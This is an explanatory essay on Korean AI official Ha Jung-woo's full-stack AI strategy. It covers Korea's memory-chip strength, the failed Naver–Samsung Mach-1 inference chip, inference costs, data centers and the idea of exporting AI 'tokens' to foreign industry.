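# Ha Jung-woo on AI chips and a full-stack AI strategy for Korea

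## Who Ha Jung-woo is and where Korea stands in AI hardware

Ha Jung-woo is a South Korean AI researcher and official who wants Korea to export complete AI systems, from memory chips to industrial services. Ha ran AI research at Naver, the country's leading search company, and became the first presidential secretary for AI in June 2025. Since 31 August 2026, Ha has been standing vice chair of the National AI Strategy Committee, which coordinates AI policy under President Lee Jae Myung. (Some English sources call it the Presidential Council on National Artificial Intelligence Strategy.) Ha's case starts from the fact that two Korean companies make most of the world's AI memory, but Korea buys the processors that use it mainly from one American company, Nvidia.

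### From Naver to the National AI Strategy Committee

Ha has a doctorate in computer engineering from Seoul National University. In the ZDNet Korea article *하정우, 국가AI전략위 상근부위원장으로…"산적한 AI 현안 단계적 해결"*, 김 (2026) reports that he headed Naver's Clova AI research lab, then the AI Innovation Center and the Future AI Center of its cloud subsidiary, and led the work on the Korean large language models HyperCLOVA and HyperCLOVA X. He therefore came to chips as a customer, since a company that trains and runs models of that size buys AI processors in bulk. Naver began trying to build a cheaper processor with Samsung while he worked there.

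As presidential secretary, Ha also served as the committee's executive secretary and guided its launch. He left in spring 2026 to run in a parliamentary by-election, which he lost. President Lee nominated him as standing vice chair on 30 August, and he took office the next day. The post has ministerial rank, according to The Korea Times' *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks*.

The post's powers are less clear than its rank. Presidential Decree No. 35735, which took effect on 4 September 2025, set up the committee to replace an earlier National AI Committee. The law firm Shin & Kim's *'AI 컨트롤타워' 국가인공지능전략위원회 구성 본격화* (2025) compares the two. The old committee dealt with major AI policies, research and investment strategy, infrastructure such as data centers, and regulation. The new one also sets long-term national strategy, coordinates policies and projects between ministries,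 and checks whether ministries carry them out. The decree also made the private-sector vice chair a full-time job and set up a council of chief AI officers, drawn from vice ministers and deputy mayors, to settle the details. The January 2026 version of the AI Basic Act, translated by the Korea Legislation Research Institute (KLRI, 2026), has separate articles on the committee and its functions.

Shin & Kim's comparison lists no power over budgets for the committee, but Ha claims some. On 8 September 2026, at an event for the committee's first anniversary, he said that it has systems for evaluating other organizations and reviewing budget planning, according to a machine translation of Money Today's *Ha Jeong-woo*. He contrasted this with the Digital Platform Government Committee, an earlier body on which he had chaired a subcommittee and which he said lacked such systems. Eight days earlier,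 at his first press briefing, he had described the same tools more narrowly, as an evaluation of each ministry's AI work and a mechanism for cooperation during budget planning, according to 김 (2026), *하정우 국가AI전략위 부위원장 "전략 넘어 성과"…취임 첫날 실행 시동*. The narrower description is probably the safer reading. A body that takes part in budget planning can argue for or against a project, which is different from allocating the money. That influence still matters because the national AI budget has tripled in a year to 9.9 trillion won ($6.7 billion) for 2026 (The Korea Times, 2026).

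The Ministry of Science and ICT, rather than Ha's committee, runs the government's purchases of AI processors, the planned National AI Computing Center and the project to build Korean models. Ha's successor as presidential secretary coordinates the ministries, and the committee works out medium- and long-term strategy. 장 (2026) described this division in *"李 정부 AI 라인 공백 끝났다"…배경훈·하정우·이해민 '3각축' 재가동 기대* on the day of the nominations. A day later, after Ha's briefing, Jie (2026) gave a conflicting account in *Korea's AI chief puts execution at heart of national AI push*, reporting that long-term planning would fall to the presidential office. 장 also reported that industry observers were already worried that three bodies with unclear boundaries would review the same projects and add steps to each decision. In his inaugural address, Ha called the committee the top "control tower" of Korean AI policy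 and promised to check in person whether the government's big programs turn into investment. He can set a direction, mediate disputes and evaluate ministries, but nothing in the committee's listed functions lets him order a data center to install a Korean chip.

### What happens when a chatbot answers

Suppose someone in Seoul asks a chatbot to summarize a contract. The request travels to a data center, a building full of servers that draws electricity from the grid, converts it to the low voltages that chips need, and uses part of it for cooling. Inside a server, an ordinary processor, the CPU, splits the text into tokens, the small units (often a word or part of a word) that a language model reads and produces. It then passes the tokens to a second processor built for the heavy arithmetic.

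That second processor is usually a GPU, or graphics processing unit. GPUs perform thousands of simple calculations at the same time. Engineers first built them to draw images and later found that neural networks need much the same kind of arithmetic. Most AI runs on GPUs because programmers can use them for almost any parallel task. An NPU, or neural processing unit, is less flexible. Its designers keep only what neural-network calculations require, hoping to get more answers per watt and per dollar.

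The model is a very long list of numbers called weights. During training, thousands of processors run through huge amounts of text for weeks or months, adjusting the weights until the model predicts that text well. Inference is the use of the finished model, with its weights fixed, to handle requests. A developer pays for a training run once but pays for inference on every request, so a popular service can spend more on inference than on training. The Korean data-center NPUs are intended for inference.

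The processor works on all the contract's tokens in parallel, and at this stage the speed of its arithmetic matters a lot. The model then writes the summary one token at a time, since each token depends on those before it. For every new token, the processor has to read the model's weights from memory, together with the key-value cache, a store of intermediate results that grows as the text gets longer. Hertz (2026), in *Exclusive CEO Interview*, explains that this makes memory the bottleneck because the arithmetic speed of chips has grown far faster over two decades than the rate at which data can move on and off them. Engineers call this gap the memory wall.

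A rough estimate of its size assumes a 70-gigabyte model, with 70 billion weights of one byte each, running on a chip like the Rebel100, an NPU from the Korean startup Rebellions. The Rebel100's published figures are 4.8 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth and about 2 quadrillion arithmetic operations a second.

- Reading the weights once takes 70 ÷ 4,800 seconds, or about 15 milliseconds.
- Each weight needs roughly two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition. That makes 140 billion operations, which take about 0.07 milliseconds.

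So the arithmetic units would be idle more than 99% of the time, and however fast they were, the chip could not generate more than about 70 tokens a second for one user. Operators solve part of this problem by batching, where the chip reads the weights once and uses them for many users' requests. But each user has a separate cache that must also be stored and read, so the memory's capacity soon matters as well as its speed. Many recent models also use only some of their weights for each token, which shortens the wait but still requires a large, fast memory.

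AI chips use several kinds of memory. SRAM sits on the processor itself and is the fastest, but it holds little data for its area. The American firms Cerebras and Groq built their chips around it. Most other AI chips rely on some form of DRAM, the standard working memory of computers. High-bandwidth memory, or HBM, consists of stacks of DRAM placed right beside the processor. A "base die" at the bottom of each stack connects the layers to the GPU. HBM offers both capacity and speed, but it is expensive. LPDDR, the low-power DRAM found in phones, is cheaper and slower. In the Naver–Samsung project, the two companies bet that LPDDR would be adequate for inference.

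After the model generates the last token, the CPU turns the tokens back into text and sends the summary to the user. Sunghyun Park, the chief executive of Rebellions, told Hertz that customers do not care which chip generated a token, only how many dollars a thousand tokens cost. Park has reason to say so because he sells inference chips, but the arithmetic above also suggests that whoever supplies fast memory cheaply has a large influence on the price of an answer.

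### Korea's position, layer by layer

Korea is strongest in memory. Chipmakers worldwide sold more than $192 billion of DRAM in the third quarter of 2026, according to Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026). The table compares the three largest makers' shares of that revenue, estimated by the research firm TrendForce, with their shares of the HBM market a quarter earlier, estimated by another research firm, Counterpoint. The details come from two reports in the Korean outlet iNews24, 박 (2026), *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장*, and 박 (2026), *삼성전자, 2Q HBM 점유율 21%→33% '껑충'*.

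| Company | DRAM revenue, Q3 2026 | Share of all DRAM, Q3 2026 | Share of HBM, Q2 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung (Korea) | $72.8 billion | 37.8% | 33% |
| SK hynix (Korea) | $55.3 billion | 28.7% | 50% |
| Micron (US) | $39.8 billion | 20.6% | 18% |

Samsung and SK hynix together take two-thirds of the world's spending on DRAM and more than four-fifths of its spending on HBM, where they are each other's main rivals. In the second quarter of 2025, SK hynix had 64% of the HBM market and Samsung had 15%. Samsung has since more than doubled its share, mostly at SK hynix's expense, and Korea's combined share has risen from 79% to 83%. Chen (2026), in *Samsung could become HBM market share leader in 2027*, reported in June that Samsung might overtake SK hynix in 2027. Samsung's recovery rests on HBM4, the newest generation, for which it used a more advanced DRAM process than its competitors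 and made the base die in its own contract-manufacturing plants. Because it has these plants, Samsung can manufacture processors to other firms' designs as well as make memory.

DRAM revenue in the third quarter was nearly five times its level a year earlier, according to Counterpoint data reported in 凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026). Nearly all of the increase came from higher prices, since the volume of memory shipped grew by only about 4%. HBM revenue almost doubled, but ordinary DRAM revenue grew so much faster that HBM's share of the total fell. Counterpoint's explanation is that AI agents, which carry out long tasks with many steps, need more CPUs alongside the GPUs, and CPUs use conventional memory. It expects prices to stay high through 2027, since most of the big new factories will not open until 2028. Korea is therefore earning a great deal from memory and has perhaps two years before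 supply catches up. It also faces a competitor outside the usual three, China's CXMT, which already takes 9% of DRAM revenue.

For processors, by contrast, Korea relies on Nvidia. In a December 2025 interview with The Asia Business Daily, Ha said that the government had secured 13,000 GPUs through a supplementary budget and that companies including Samsung, SK, Hyundai Motor and Naver had secured 260,000. Asked about the reliance on Nvidia, he compared GPUs to a ticket for entering the competition and said that Korea would strengthen its own NPUs over the medium to long term. Nine months later, at the committee's anniversary, he named the supply of GPUs as its most effective work of the year, and the committee reported that the country had secured more than 10,000 from Nvidia's Vera Rubin generation. The week before, he had told reporters that Korea still did not have enough GPUs and that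 dependence on a particular company could become a danger. Korea also exports memory that it then buys back inside far more expensive Nvidia processors. Samsung began commercial shipments of HBM4 in February 2026, which Reuters described as a bid to catch up in supplying parts for those processors.

There are Korean alternatives to those processors, but they come from young, small firms. Rebellions and FuriosaAI are fabless, meaning they design chips and pay others to manufacture them. Rebellions was founded in 2020, and investors valued it at about $2.34 billion in March 2026, as much as Samsung's DRAM business took in every three days in the third quarter.

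On his first day, Ha put data centers and electricity near the top of his list, though they get less attention abroad than chips do. Korean NPUs need both, just as Nvidia GPUs do. Ha named building permits for data centers as a priority among the regulatory problems and said the committee would work with the officials drafting the country's next long-term electricity plan so that power would not delay construction.

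Korea has more to show in AI models than most countries. Naver has HyperCLOVA X, and the government is funding a national project to develop foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which others build services. The science ministry has already brought one of these models, made by the startup Upstage, into its review of research budgets, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Government R&D Budget Review Led by AI with Upstage Participation* (2026). Ha has also said that some of the project's companies now offer their models worldwide through OpenRouter, an online marketplace for AI models. Being listed there doesn't prove demand, however, and The Korea Times reported growing doubts about how the project evaluates its models, what people will use them for, and whether they can compete with the world's best. Ha said that Korea needs to be able to build its own frontier models,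 and that the committee should review whether the project still serves that purpose.

In the December interview, Ha described Korea's mix of energy, memory, NPUs, data centers, language models and industrial robots as relatively well balanced, but the revenue is not. Memory earns more than $120 billion a quarter from customers worldwide, while Korean companies are still looking for buyers for the processors and models meant to build on it. Ha's strategy depends on whether Korea can sell these products as well as memory.

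## The inference chip Naver and Samsung tried to build

Naver and Samsung tried to build a processor called Mach-1 during Ha's time at Naver. It was meant to run trained language models cheaply, using low-power memory instead of HBM. The companies reportedly ended their partnership in 2024, before the first chips were due, and in 2026 Naver decided to use Nvidia's hardware for its new data-center capacity.

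### From memory research to Mach-1

The project began as research into memory and compression. Naver and Samsung signed a memorandum of understanding on 6 December 2022. NAVER said it brought experience of running large models in services with 36 million daily users, and compression software that ran models two to three times as fast even on GPUs. Samsung (2022) offered chip design and manufacturing expertise and a range of new memory products, including memory that does some of the arithmetic itself. The partners planned to start with compression before moving on to these products. Neither announcement proposed a processor to replace Nvidia's, and the executive who represented Samsung at the signing worked in memory sales.

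A year later, on 19 December 2023, they demonstrated their processor design at an event held by the science ministry, running HyperCLOVA X on an FPGA. An FPGA is a chip whose circuits can be reconfigured after it leaves the factory, and engineers use it to test a design before paying to manufacture it. Asia Economy's *Naver to Complete Its Own AI Semiconductor* reported that Kim Yuwon, chief executive of Naver Cloud, promised a prototype of the real chip within 18 months. Naver planned to use the chip first and then sell it to other businesses. DIGITIMES reported that the FPGA could not support Naver's cloud services, and that the partners expected the final chip to have eight units of LPDDR5X, a recent generation of low-power memory.

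On 20 March 2024, Kyung Kye-hyun, the head of Samsung's chip business, introduced Mach-1 to shareholders. He said Samsung had finished testing the design on FPGAs and was designing the chip itself, as Asia Economy's *'1st Place Reclaim' Declared by Samsung Electronics* reported. He expected the chip by the end of the year and a complete system in early 2025.

Two days later, KED Global's *Samsung to supply $752 million in Mach-1 AI chips to Naver* (2024) reported, citing unnamed sources, that Samsung hoped to charge about 5 million won ($3,756) per chip, a tenth of Nvidia's price, and that Naver wanted 150,000 to 200,000 chips by the end of 2024. At that price, 200,000 chips would come to the reported total of 1 trillion won ($752 million). The sources said the companies were still negotiating the volume and price, although TechRadar's *'Wean itself off Nvidia'* described a signed agreement.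 The delivery date is also hard to reconcile with Kyung's schedule, since Samsung could hardly have delivered 150,000 chips by the time it expected to produce the first ones. The $752 million is better understood as the order the companies hoped for than as a sale.

### Four-bit numbers and cheaper memory

Mach-1 was for inference only, which allowed its designers to use less precise numbers. Training changes each weight by tiny amounts, so it needs fairly high precision, but a finished model can usually tolerate some rounding. Most developers stored weights in 16 bits, enough for 65,536 values, while Naver and Samsung used 4 bits, enough for 16. In the usual method, software divides the weights into small groups, stores a scaling factor for each group, and rounds every weight to the nearest of the 16 levels. A Naver spokesperson said the rounding had little effect on the model's performance,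 DIGITIMES reported.

The smaller weights made slower memory an option. Lee Dongsoo, the Naver Cloud executive in charge of its chip strategy, compared making HBM to hand embroidery and said LPDDR would be cheaper because factories could mass-produce it. But LPDDR is slower, so a chip that uses it can keep up with one that uses HBM only if it reads less data.

The table gives an example of a model with 70 billion weights on a chip that reads 1 terabyte a second from memory, assuming that memory is the only limit on speed. In the first case, the chip serves a single user with a short conversation. In the second, it serves 20 users at once, each with a conversation of 10,000 tokens.

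| | 16-bit weights | 4-bit weights |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the weights | 140 GB | 35 GB |
| One user: maximum tokens a second | 7 | 29 |
| 20 users: data read for each new token | 206 GB | 101 GB |
| 20 users: maximum tokens a second, each | 5 | 10 |
| 20 users: maximum tokens a second, total | 97 | 199 |

For one user, compression makes the chip four times as fast. That matters for a chatbot because NAVER Cloud's *AI semiconductors* (2026) estimates that a model has to produce roughly 10 to 100 words a second to stay ahead of a reader. One terabyte a second may be too high for Mach-1, though. Eight typical LPDDR5X packages, each with 64 data lines running at 8.5 gigabits a second, would supply a little over half of that, enough for about 16 tokens a second with 4-bit weights.

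With 20 users, batching raises the chip's total output, but the advantage of compression falls to about twofold because the chip must also read each user's key-value cache. In a model built like Meta's Llama 3 70B, the cache takes about 0.33 megabytes per token at 16 bits, so 20 conversations of 10,000 tokens need 66 gigabytes. Compressing the weights doesn't shrink the cache, although engineers can compress it separately, which also reduces precision.

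A chip with HBM can also use 4-bit weights. With the Rebel100's memory speed of 4.8 terabytes a second, the compressed model could produce about 137 tokens a second for one user. Mach-1 therefore had little prospect of beating HBM chips on speed, and the argument for building it depended on the cost and energy of each token.

### The claim of eightfold efficiency

At the December 2023 demonstration, Naver and Samsung said their design was eight times as power-efficient as the competition. According to DIGITIMES, they had compared it with commercial products from Nvidia and Google, running Meta's LLaMA model at the same speed. *Samsung and Naver Developing an AI Chip*, by btarunr, identifies the Nvidia product as the H100, the company's main data-center GPU at the time, and notes that Naver had not disclosed how many tokens its own design could produce. Retellings such as Evertiq's *Samsung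 AI chip is '8x more power efficient than Nvidia GPU'* left out most of this detail.

The chip's low numerical precision probably explains much of the result. Naver's spokesperson said it used 4 bits where rival products typically used 16, which suggests but doesn't confirm that the H100 ran the model at 16 bits. If so, the Korean design read only a quarter as much weight data. Moving data uses a lot of the energy in inference, so this alone could account for a factor of up to four. The LPDDR and the specialized circuits would then account for the remaining factor of two or more.

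Nvidia's customers can get most of the same saving by storing 4-bit weights on an H100 and expanding them just before the multiplication. Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, which it announced two days before Kyung's speech, can multiply 4-bit numbers directly. Naver had claimed large gains from compression on GPUs in 2022. A fair test would have used 4-bit weights on both chips.

Running both systems at the same speed may also have favored the Korean design. GPUs use less energy per token when they serve many users at once. If the testers slowed an H100 to the pace of an FPGA prototype, it would have spent much of its time drawing power while waiting for work. Press accounts don't give the number of users or make clear whether the companies measured the FPGA's power or estimated the finished chip's.

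Kyung repeated the number in March 2024 and added a second one, saying that Mach-1 would cut the memory bottleneck to one-eighth and make power efficiency eight times better. Both figures were targets, since his engineers were still designing the chip. Mach-1 would plausibly have used much less energy than a GPU running at 16 bits, but the test gives little reason to expect an eightfold advantage over a busy GPU using the same 4-bit weights.

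### Why Naver wanted a say in chip design

Naver wanted to influence the hardware because GPUs waste part of what compression saves. NAVER Cloud (2025) explains that a GPU must convert 4-bit weights back into a larger format, which causes delays. Engineers can also remove weights that hardly affect the answer, but this leaves irregular gaps in the data, and GPUs work best when thousands of cores do the same thing to regular blocks. As a result, a compressed model sometimes runs more slowly than the original. The company that trained the model knows which weights it can round or remove, and can design a chip around them. Naver claimed in 2022 that its compression sped up models on GPUs, which suggests that good software can avoid at least some of these problems.

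Naver also had commercial reasons. It could see from its own traffic which calculations cost it the most, and a second supplier would strengthen its bargaining position with Nvidia. In Asia Economy's *Naver Collaborates with Samsung Electronics and Intel*, Kim Yangpaeng of the Korea Institute for Industrial Economics and Trade predicted a need for chips specialized for particular fields and said the companies that use chips know best what the specialized ones should do.

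Ha made few recorded remarks about the project. Kim Yuwon and Lee Dongsoo, not Ha, made Naver's public case for it, including the claims about price and efficiency. The most direct evidence of Ha's view is one slide for a talk in April 2024. Under a heading about AI chips and the sustainability of generative AI, he listed Intel beside infrastructure for training and Samsung beside infrastructure for inference. He wrote that the inference infrastructure should handle large numbers of small requests efficiently, with little power and at low cost. He did not name Mach-1 on the slide or repeat the eightfold claim. Elsewhere in the talk he presented sovereign AI as protection against technological, economic and cultural dependence, but the chip slide was mainly about the cost of running services.

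Intel already supplied Naver. In October 2023, according to KED Global, Naver replaced Nvidia GPUs with Intel CPUs in the servers for Naver Place, its map service, where it also expected to use Mach-1. In April 2024, Ha and Lee Dongsoo attended Intel's conference in Arizona, where Intel announced a partnership with Naver around Gaudi, its AI accelerator. The two companies set up a laboratory with Seoul National University and others to test Gaudi and write open-source software for it. In Asia Economy's *Kwon Myung-sook, President of Intel Korea, "Creating an Open AI Ecosystem"*, Kwon said the aim was to avoid depending on particular companies or technologies. Software was the difficult part because most AI developers write for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. NAVER Cloud acknowledged in 2025 that newcomers to AI chips had not yet produced software good enough to replace what developers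 already used.

### How the partnership ended

By then, Naver and Samsung were arguing over who deserved credit for Mach-1. In late March 2024, Samsung talked publicly about a successor, Mach-2, without mentioning Naver. Lee Dongsoo complained on social media that Naver had proposed Mach-1 and planned its development, but that Naver's name had disappeared. Samsung officials replied that the companies were working well together, according to TweakTown's *Samsung and Naver having issues over the leadership of Mach-1 AI chip*, citing the Korean newspaper Chosun. Asia Economy reported that Samsung was responsible for designing and producing the chip and Naver for designing its core software, which is consistent with both accounts.

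*Samsung splits from Naver on AI accelerator project, pursues independent development* (Chen, September 2024) cited reports that the two companies had separated over conflicts of interest and concerns about the product's competitiveness. One conflict may have been over customers, since Naver planned to sell the chip to other businesses and Samsung was reportedly discussing it with Microsoft and Meta.

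Chen reported that Samsung would continue developing Mach-1 alone, but the chip seems never to have reached the market. Samsung has since had trouble with other custom chips. In May, SamMobile (2026) relayed a Korean report that Samsung's inference processor for OpenAI had run into difficulties. A week later, Farooqui (2026) wrote in *Meta reportedly ends custom chip development work with Samsung* that Samsung had suspended work on a chip for Meta at Meta's request. In July, 박 (2026) reported in *삼성전자, AI PC용 가속기 개발…AI칩 개발 경쟁 가세* that the same Samsung division was developing GAIA, an AI accelerator for personal computers. Woo Dong-hyuk, who had helped design Google's first AI processors before leading Samsung's strategy for advanced AI chips, left Samsung that month, according to 이 (2026) in *삼성 AI 반도체 프로젝트 이끌던 '우동혁' 수석부사장 퇴사*.

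### Naver's return to Nvidia

Naver had kept working with Nvidia throughout. *Why Naver, Nvidia are teaming up for 'sovereign AI'* (Jie, 2024) describes a meeting between the two companies' top executives in California in mid-2024, while Naver's projects with Samsung and Intel were still under way. Korean companies later secured 260,000 Nvidia GPUs, about 60,000 of them for Naver's public cloud, according to Nanos, Nishball and Patel in *Naver*.

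Naver's chip specialists doubted that Nvidia's newer products were good value for inference. Lee (2025), in *The Era of Reasoning-Driven AI Models*, compared four Nvidia GPUs, from the A100 to the B200, and found that the newer ones generated fewer tokens per dollar of hardware.

Naver nevertheless chose Nvidia for its largest expansion. In June 2026, NVIDIA (2026) announced that Naver would build on DSX, a platform that combines Nvidia's chips and software with data center designs. The first stage would add 55 megawatts at Naver's site in Sejong, and the companies hoped to reach a gigawatt eventually. Nvidia promised the lowest cost per token, which was also the purpose of Mach-1, but its announcement included no comparison with other chips.

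The choice makes sense because Naver now plans to rent computing power to other companies, many of which will bring software written for Nvidia's GPUs. A chip designed around Naver's own compressed models would be of little use to them, even if it ran HyperCLOVA X more cheaply. Naver is also basing new versions of HyperCLOVA X on Nemotron 3 Ultra, an open model from Nvidia, and training it further on its own data. Naver can still compress the result, and it wrote in January 2026 that its research on chips for compressed models was continuing. But with Nvidia supplying both the starting model and the processors, a separate Korean chip would have to save enough money to justify rewriting and maintaining software for it.

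Nvidia can also help pay for the buildings. In July 2026, Nvidia announced a plan to expand the Sejong project to 200 megawatts by 2028 and to invest $1 billion in Naver, provided that Naver secures at least $9 billion from other sources. The $9 billion is more than Naver's sales in 2025 and about 12 times the value of the reported Mach-1 order. At the time of the announcement, the investment firm Brookfield had made a nonbinding offer to provide up to $9 billion.

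## Ha's argument for linking chips, data centers, models and services

Ha made his fullest public case for the strategy on 2 September 2026, two days after taking office, in a keynote on national AI infrastructure at a National Assembly forum on robots. He wants Korean companies to run their own data centers, use Korean chips and factory data in them, and sell the output to industry worldwide. iNews24 reported the speech at length, and Ha made parts of the same argument in several other talks that summer.

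### How his case changed after 2025

In late 2025, after Korean companies secured 260,000 GPUs from Nvidia, Ha told reporters that Korea had the world's third-largest AI infrastructure by GPU volume, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea to officially launch 'two-track' strategy to develop text-based, physical AI models*. In December, he told The Asia Business Daily that no other country had Korea's mix of layers, from energy to robots. He thought some countries would accept a Korean system that cost slightly more than China's, or performed slightly worse, because depending on Korea would be less risky. The main foreign prospect he described was Stargate, a 5-gigawatt data center project in the United Arab Emirates, which had proposed developing 4 gigawatts of it with Korea.

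By the summer of 2026, Ha was talking more about what data centers produce and who keeps the money. He wanted Korea to become an "intelligence exporter", and he now warned about losing access to American technology as well as about dependence on China. His policy of using GPUs now and Korean NPUs later hardly changed. On 12 November, he said he was not very concerned about the delivery schedule for the 260,000 GPUs, according to 이데일리's *하정우 "엔비디아 GPU 26만장 공급 우려 無…韓 지능 수출국 도약"* (2026).

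### Losing access to a model

In June 2026, the US government imposed export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the most capable models of the American company Anthropic, and lifted them after 18 days. Ha discussed the episode in July, while he was out of government, in a lecture to business leaders on the island of Jeju. He said that governments were starting to manage AI as a strategic asset, as they had nuclear weapons, and would restrict exports of powerful models. Financial News reported him as saying that a country therefore needed at least one excellent model of its own. At his first press briefing as vice chair, he added that controls could return at any time and that unequal access to the best models could open gaps between countries' capabilities, according to The Korea Times.

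A hosted model is easier to cut off than a chip. It stays on the developer's servers, so a foreign customer loses it when access ends, while an installed GPU keeps working. But the June controls were short and applied to one company's models, and the cheapest protection against a repeat is a second foreign supplier. An open model also offers protection, because no government can take back weights that a Korean company has downloaded. Naver already has this protection, since it bases new versions of HyperCLOVA X on an open model from Nvidia.

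Neither option secures access to the next generation of models, and a government that restricts the strongest models is unlikely to let companies publish their weights. At a seminar that Ha's committee held on 20 July, Lee Ki-min, a professor at the Korean university KAIST, raised a related worry that if Korea gave up on models to concentrate on memory, a change in another country's policy could leave it dependent on foreign technology. He argued that Korea should keep the ability to develop good models, even if it can't match the best ones yet. This goal is more modest than Ha's and easier to defend, because a team that knows how to train models can start again from whatever is available. But it doesn't require Korean chips, and Ha's case for those rests on his definition of sovereign AI.

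### What sovereign AI includes

In his September speech, Ha said that a model that understands Korean culture is only part of "sovereign AI", a term many people use to mean a model trained on a country's own language and culture. He said a country that wants to develop and run top models reliably also needs electricity, chips, data centers, people who can operate a cloud service, and experience of using AI in particular industries. He conceded that Korea can't do all of this alone, but said it should build the capabilities it can and be able to decide for itself which foreign partners to use for the rest. In July he had described the goal more ambitiously, as taking the lead in as many of these areas as possible.

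The concession answers the objection that no country can supply every layer, since even the United States buys most of its HBM from Korea. But it also makes the definition broad. Almost any mixture of domestic and imported parts could qualify, including Naver's planned data center with Nvidia's chips and a model built on one of Nvidia's models. A stricter test would be how long Korea would need to replace a partner that withdrew. Korea needs no partner for memory, but replacing its supplier of the GPUs used to train large models would probably take years.

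The layers Ha lists also vary. In his inaugural address, he spoke of linking semiconductors, data centers and physical AI (robots and other machines controlled by AI) into one ecosystem (안, 2026, *하정우 국가AI전략위 부위원장 "AI 3대 강국 위해 국가 역량 총결집"*). Two days later, he called for a "full-stack" industry that also included chip manufacturing, chip design, software and models.

Members of his committee had already asked for something more precise. At the July seminar, Park Tae-woong, who chairs its subcommittee on AI in the public sector, said the committee should map the full stack and look for openings where hardware and software meet. If it could narrow these to three or four, Korea would have the resources to try them in parallel. Lee Yoon-soo, a vice president in Samsung's mobile division, wanted to keep every layer. He said Korea was supplying parts for a market that Nvidia and other big companies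 had set up, and needed to design the whole system to lead. But he accepted that Korea couldn't be the best at everything and had to set priorities. Shin Jeong-gyu, another committee member, suggested asking which technologies would still be separate fields in two or three years, since he expected ordinary software to absorb many of them, iNews24 reported.

Park's proposal is the most useful of these, because ministries could use a list of three or four openings to decide what to leave out. Ha gave a partial answer on 8 September, when he said industrial use mattered most, particularly in manufacturing. The government's spending plans emphasize other layers. At a forum of the National Economic Advisory Council in November, experts said the three megaprojects, the government's main investment program for AI and chips, concentrated too much on chip factories and data centers. They wanted the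 program to also cover processors, manufacturing data and the use of AI, according to *김정관 산업부 장관 “3대 메가프로젝트로 저성장 끊어내고 AI 강국으로 도약”* (최, 2026).

### The token factory

On 28 August, two days before his nomination, Ha lectured on AI chips in the southwestern city of Gwangju. He said that memory, data and power would decide which countries and companies could compete, and that Korea should treat AI chips as a strategic asset, not just an industry with good and bad years. Herald Economy reported that data centers were turning from buildings full of servers into factories that produce intelligence.

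At the National Assembly, Ha called data centers "token factories". They take in electricity, water, GPUs and data, and produce tokens, which can represent words, code or movements. In one common method for movements, engineers divide the range of each robot joint into a few hundred numbered steps and train a model to predict the next number, much as a language model predicts the next word. Ha said that if Korea could supply the tokens that move robots in the world's shipyards and car factories, it would be on its way to exporting intelligence.

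Suppose a welding robot in a Philadelphia shipyard finds a gap between two steel plates that is wider than the drawing shows. It sends images to a data center in Korea, where a model computes a new welding plan and returns it as tokens. The table shows who would be paid if an American cloud company rented the data center, and who would be paid under Ha's plan.

| Layer | Data center rented to a foreign company | Ha's Korean stack |
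|---|---|---|
| Robot service sold to the shipyard | Foreign software company | Korean robotics or shipbuilding company |
| Model | Foreign AI developer | Korean AI developer |
| Cloud service | Foreign cloud company | Korean cloud company |
| Processor | Nvidia | Korean NPU designer and its manufacturer, plus Nvidia wherever GPUs remain |
| Memory | Samsung, SK hynix or Micron | Samsung or SK hynix |
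| Building and electricity | Korean landlord, builders and power company | Korean builders and power company |
| Undersea cable | Cable owners, Korean or foreign | Cable owners, Korean or foreign |

Ha said that building many data centers and renting them to big foreign technology companies would leave little of the value in Korea. Telecompaper headlined its report on the speech *Korea must avoid becoming 'AI infrastructure subcontractor'*. A rough estimate of electricity costs supports his argument. Naver's site in Sejong, if it expands to 200 megawatts as planned, would use about 1.75 billion kilowatt-hours a year at full power. At 180 won per kilowatt-hour, roughly the Korean industrial rate, the annual bill would be about 315 billion won ($213 million). The funding attached to that expansion is at least $10 billion, so five years of electricity would cost about a tenth as much. Ha also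 pointed out that data centers employ few people.

Korean memory companies, however, earn money in both columns. Ha's plan would add the income from processors, cloud services, models and robot services, along with their risks. A Korean operator that buys its own processors has to find customers before the hardware becomes outdated, while a data center landlord collects rent whether or not the tenant's AI sells.

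The operator would also face falling prices. In the Jeju lecture, Ha said that the big technology companies were trying to lower the price of each token, and that Korea should aim for data centers with more valuable output, according to *하정우 “우리가 가야 할 길은 부가가치가 큰 AIDC”* (김, 2026). He expects Korea's advantage to come from industrial data, including what experienced workers know but have never written down. For example, Korea has many veteran welders who know how to judge a bad gap, and AI developers can't find that knowledge on the internet.

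It is less clear that Korea can keep this advantage. General models are improving quickly. Ha said the best scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very difficult questions, had risen from under 10 in late 2024 to between 50 and 60. A strong foreign model with a modest amount of shipyard data might soon do nearly as well as a specialized Korean one. Korean manufacturers are also free to share their data with foreign companies. Ha said in Jeju that this data was the reason Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wanted partnerships with them. A Korean shipbuilder that trained its robots with Nvidia could end up improving the foreign stack.

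Some Korean robot models may be competitive. At the committee's anniversary event, Shin Jin-woo of KAIST, who chairs its subcommittee on technology and infrastructure, said that Korean researchers had built a robot model this year that surpassed Nvidia's. According to Money Today, he did not name a test to support this, and he also asked for more GPUs in the same remarks.

### Sending tokens abroad

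A data center exports its tokens through optical cables rather than by ship or plane. Ha said that Korea's undersea cables were relatively weak and that the country had too few direct routes across the Pacific. He compared them to an unpaved road with one or two lanes and called for large investments.

Tokens need very little cable capacity, although the comparison suggests a shortage. If a million robots each received 100 tokens a second, at 4 bytes per token, the traffic would be 3.2 gigabits a second. A single modern transpacific cable can carry more than 100 terabits a second, about 30,000 times as much. The images that robots send to the data center are much larger, but at 5 megabits a second per robot, a million robots would produce 5 terabits a second, which would still fit on one cable. New cables would be more valuable as backups and shorter routes than as extra capacity.

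Distance is a harder problem. Philadelphia is about 11,000 kilometers from Seoul, and light travels through glass fiber at about 200,000 kilometers a second. A signal would therefore need at least 0.11 seconds for a round trip, even on a perfectly straight cable and excluding the model's computing time. That is fast enough to plan a new weld but too slow to keep a robot balanced or stop its arm when it touches something, because the controllers for such tasks adjust the motors hundreds of times a second.

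Ha recognized this problem within Korea and proposed placing small, modular data centers near industrial complexes because robots need quick responses. A robot in Philadelphia also needs quick responses, so most of its inference would have to run on the robot or near the shipyard. A shipyard that builds naval vessels might also refuse to send images of them abroad.

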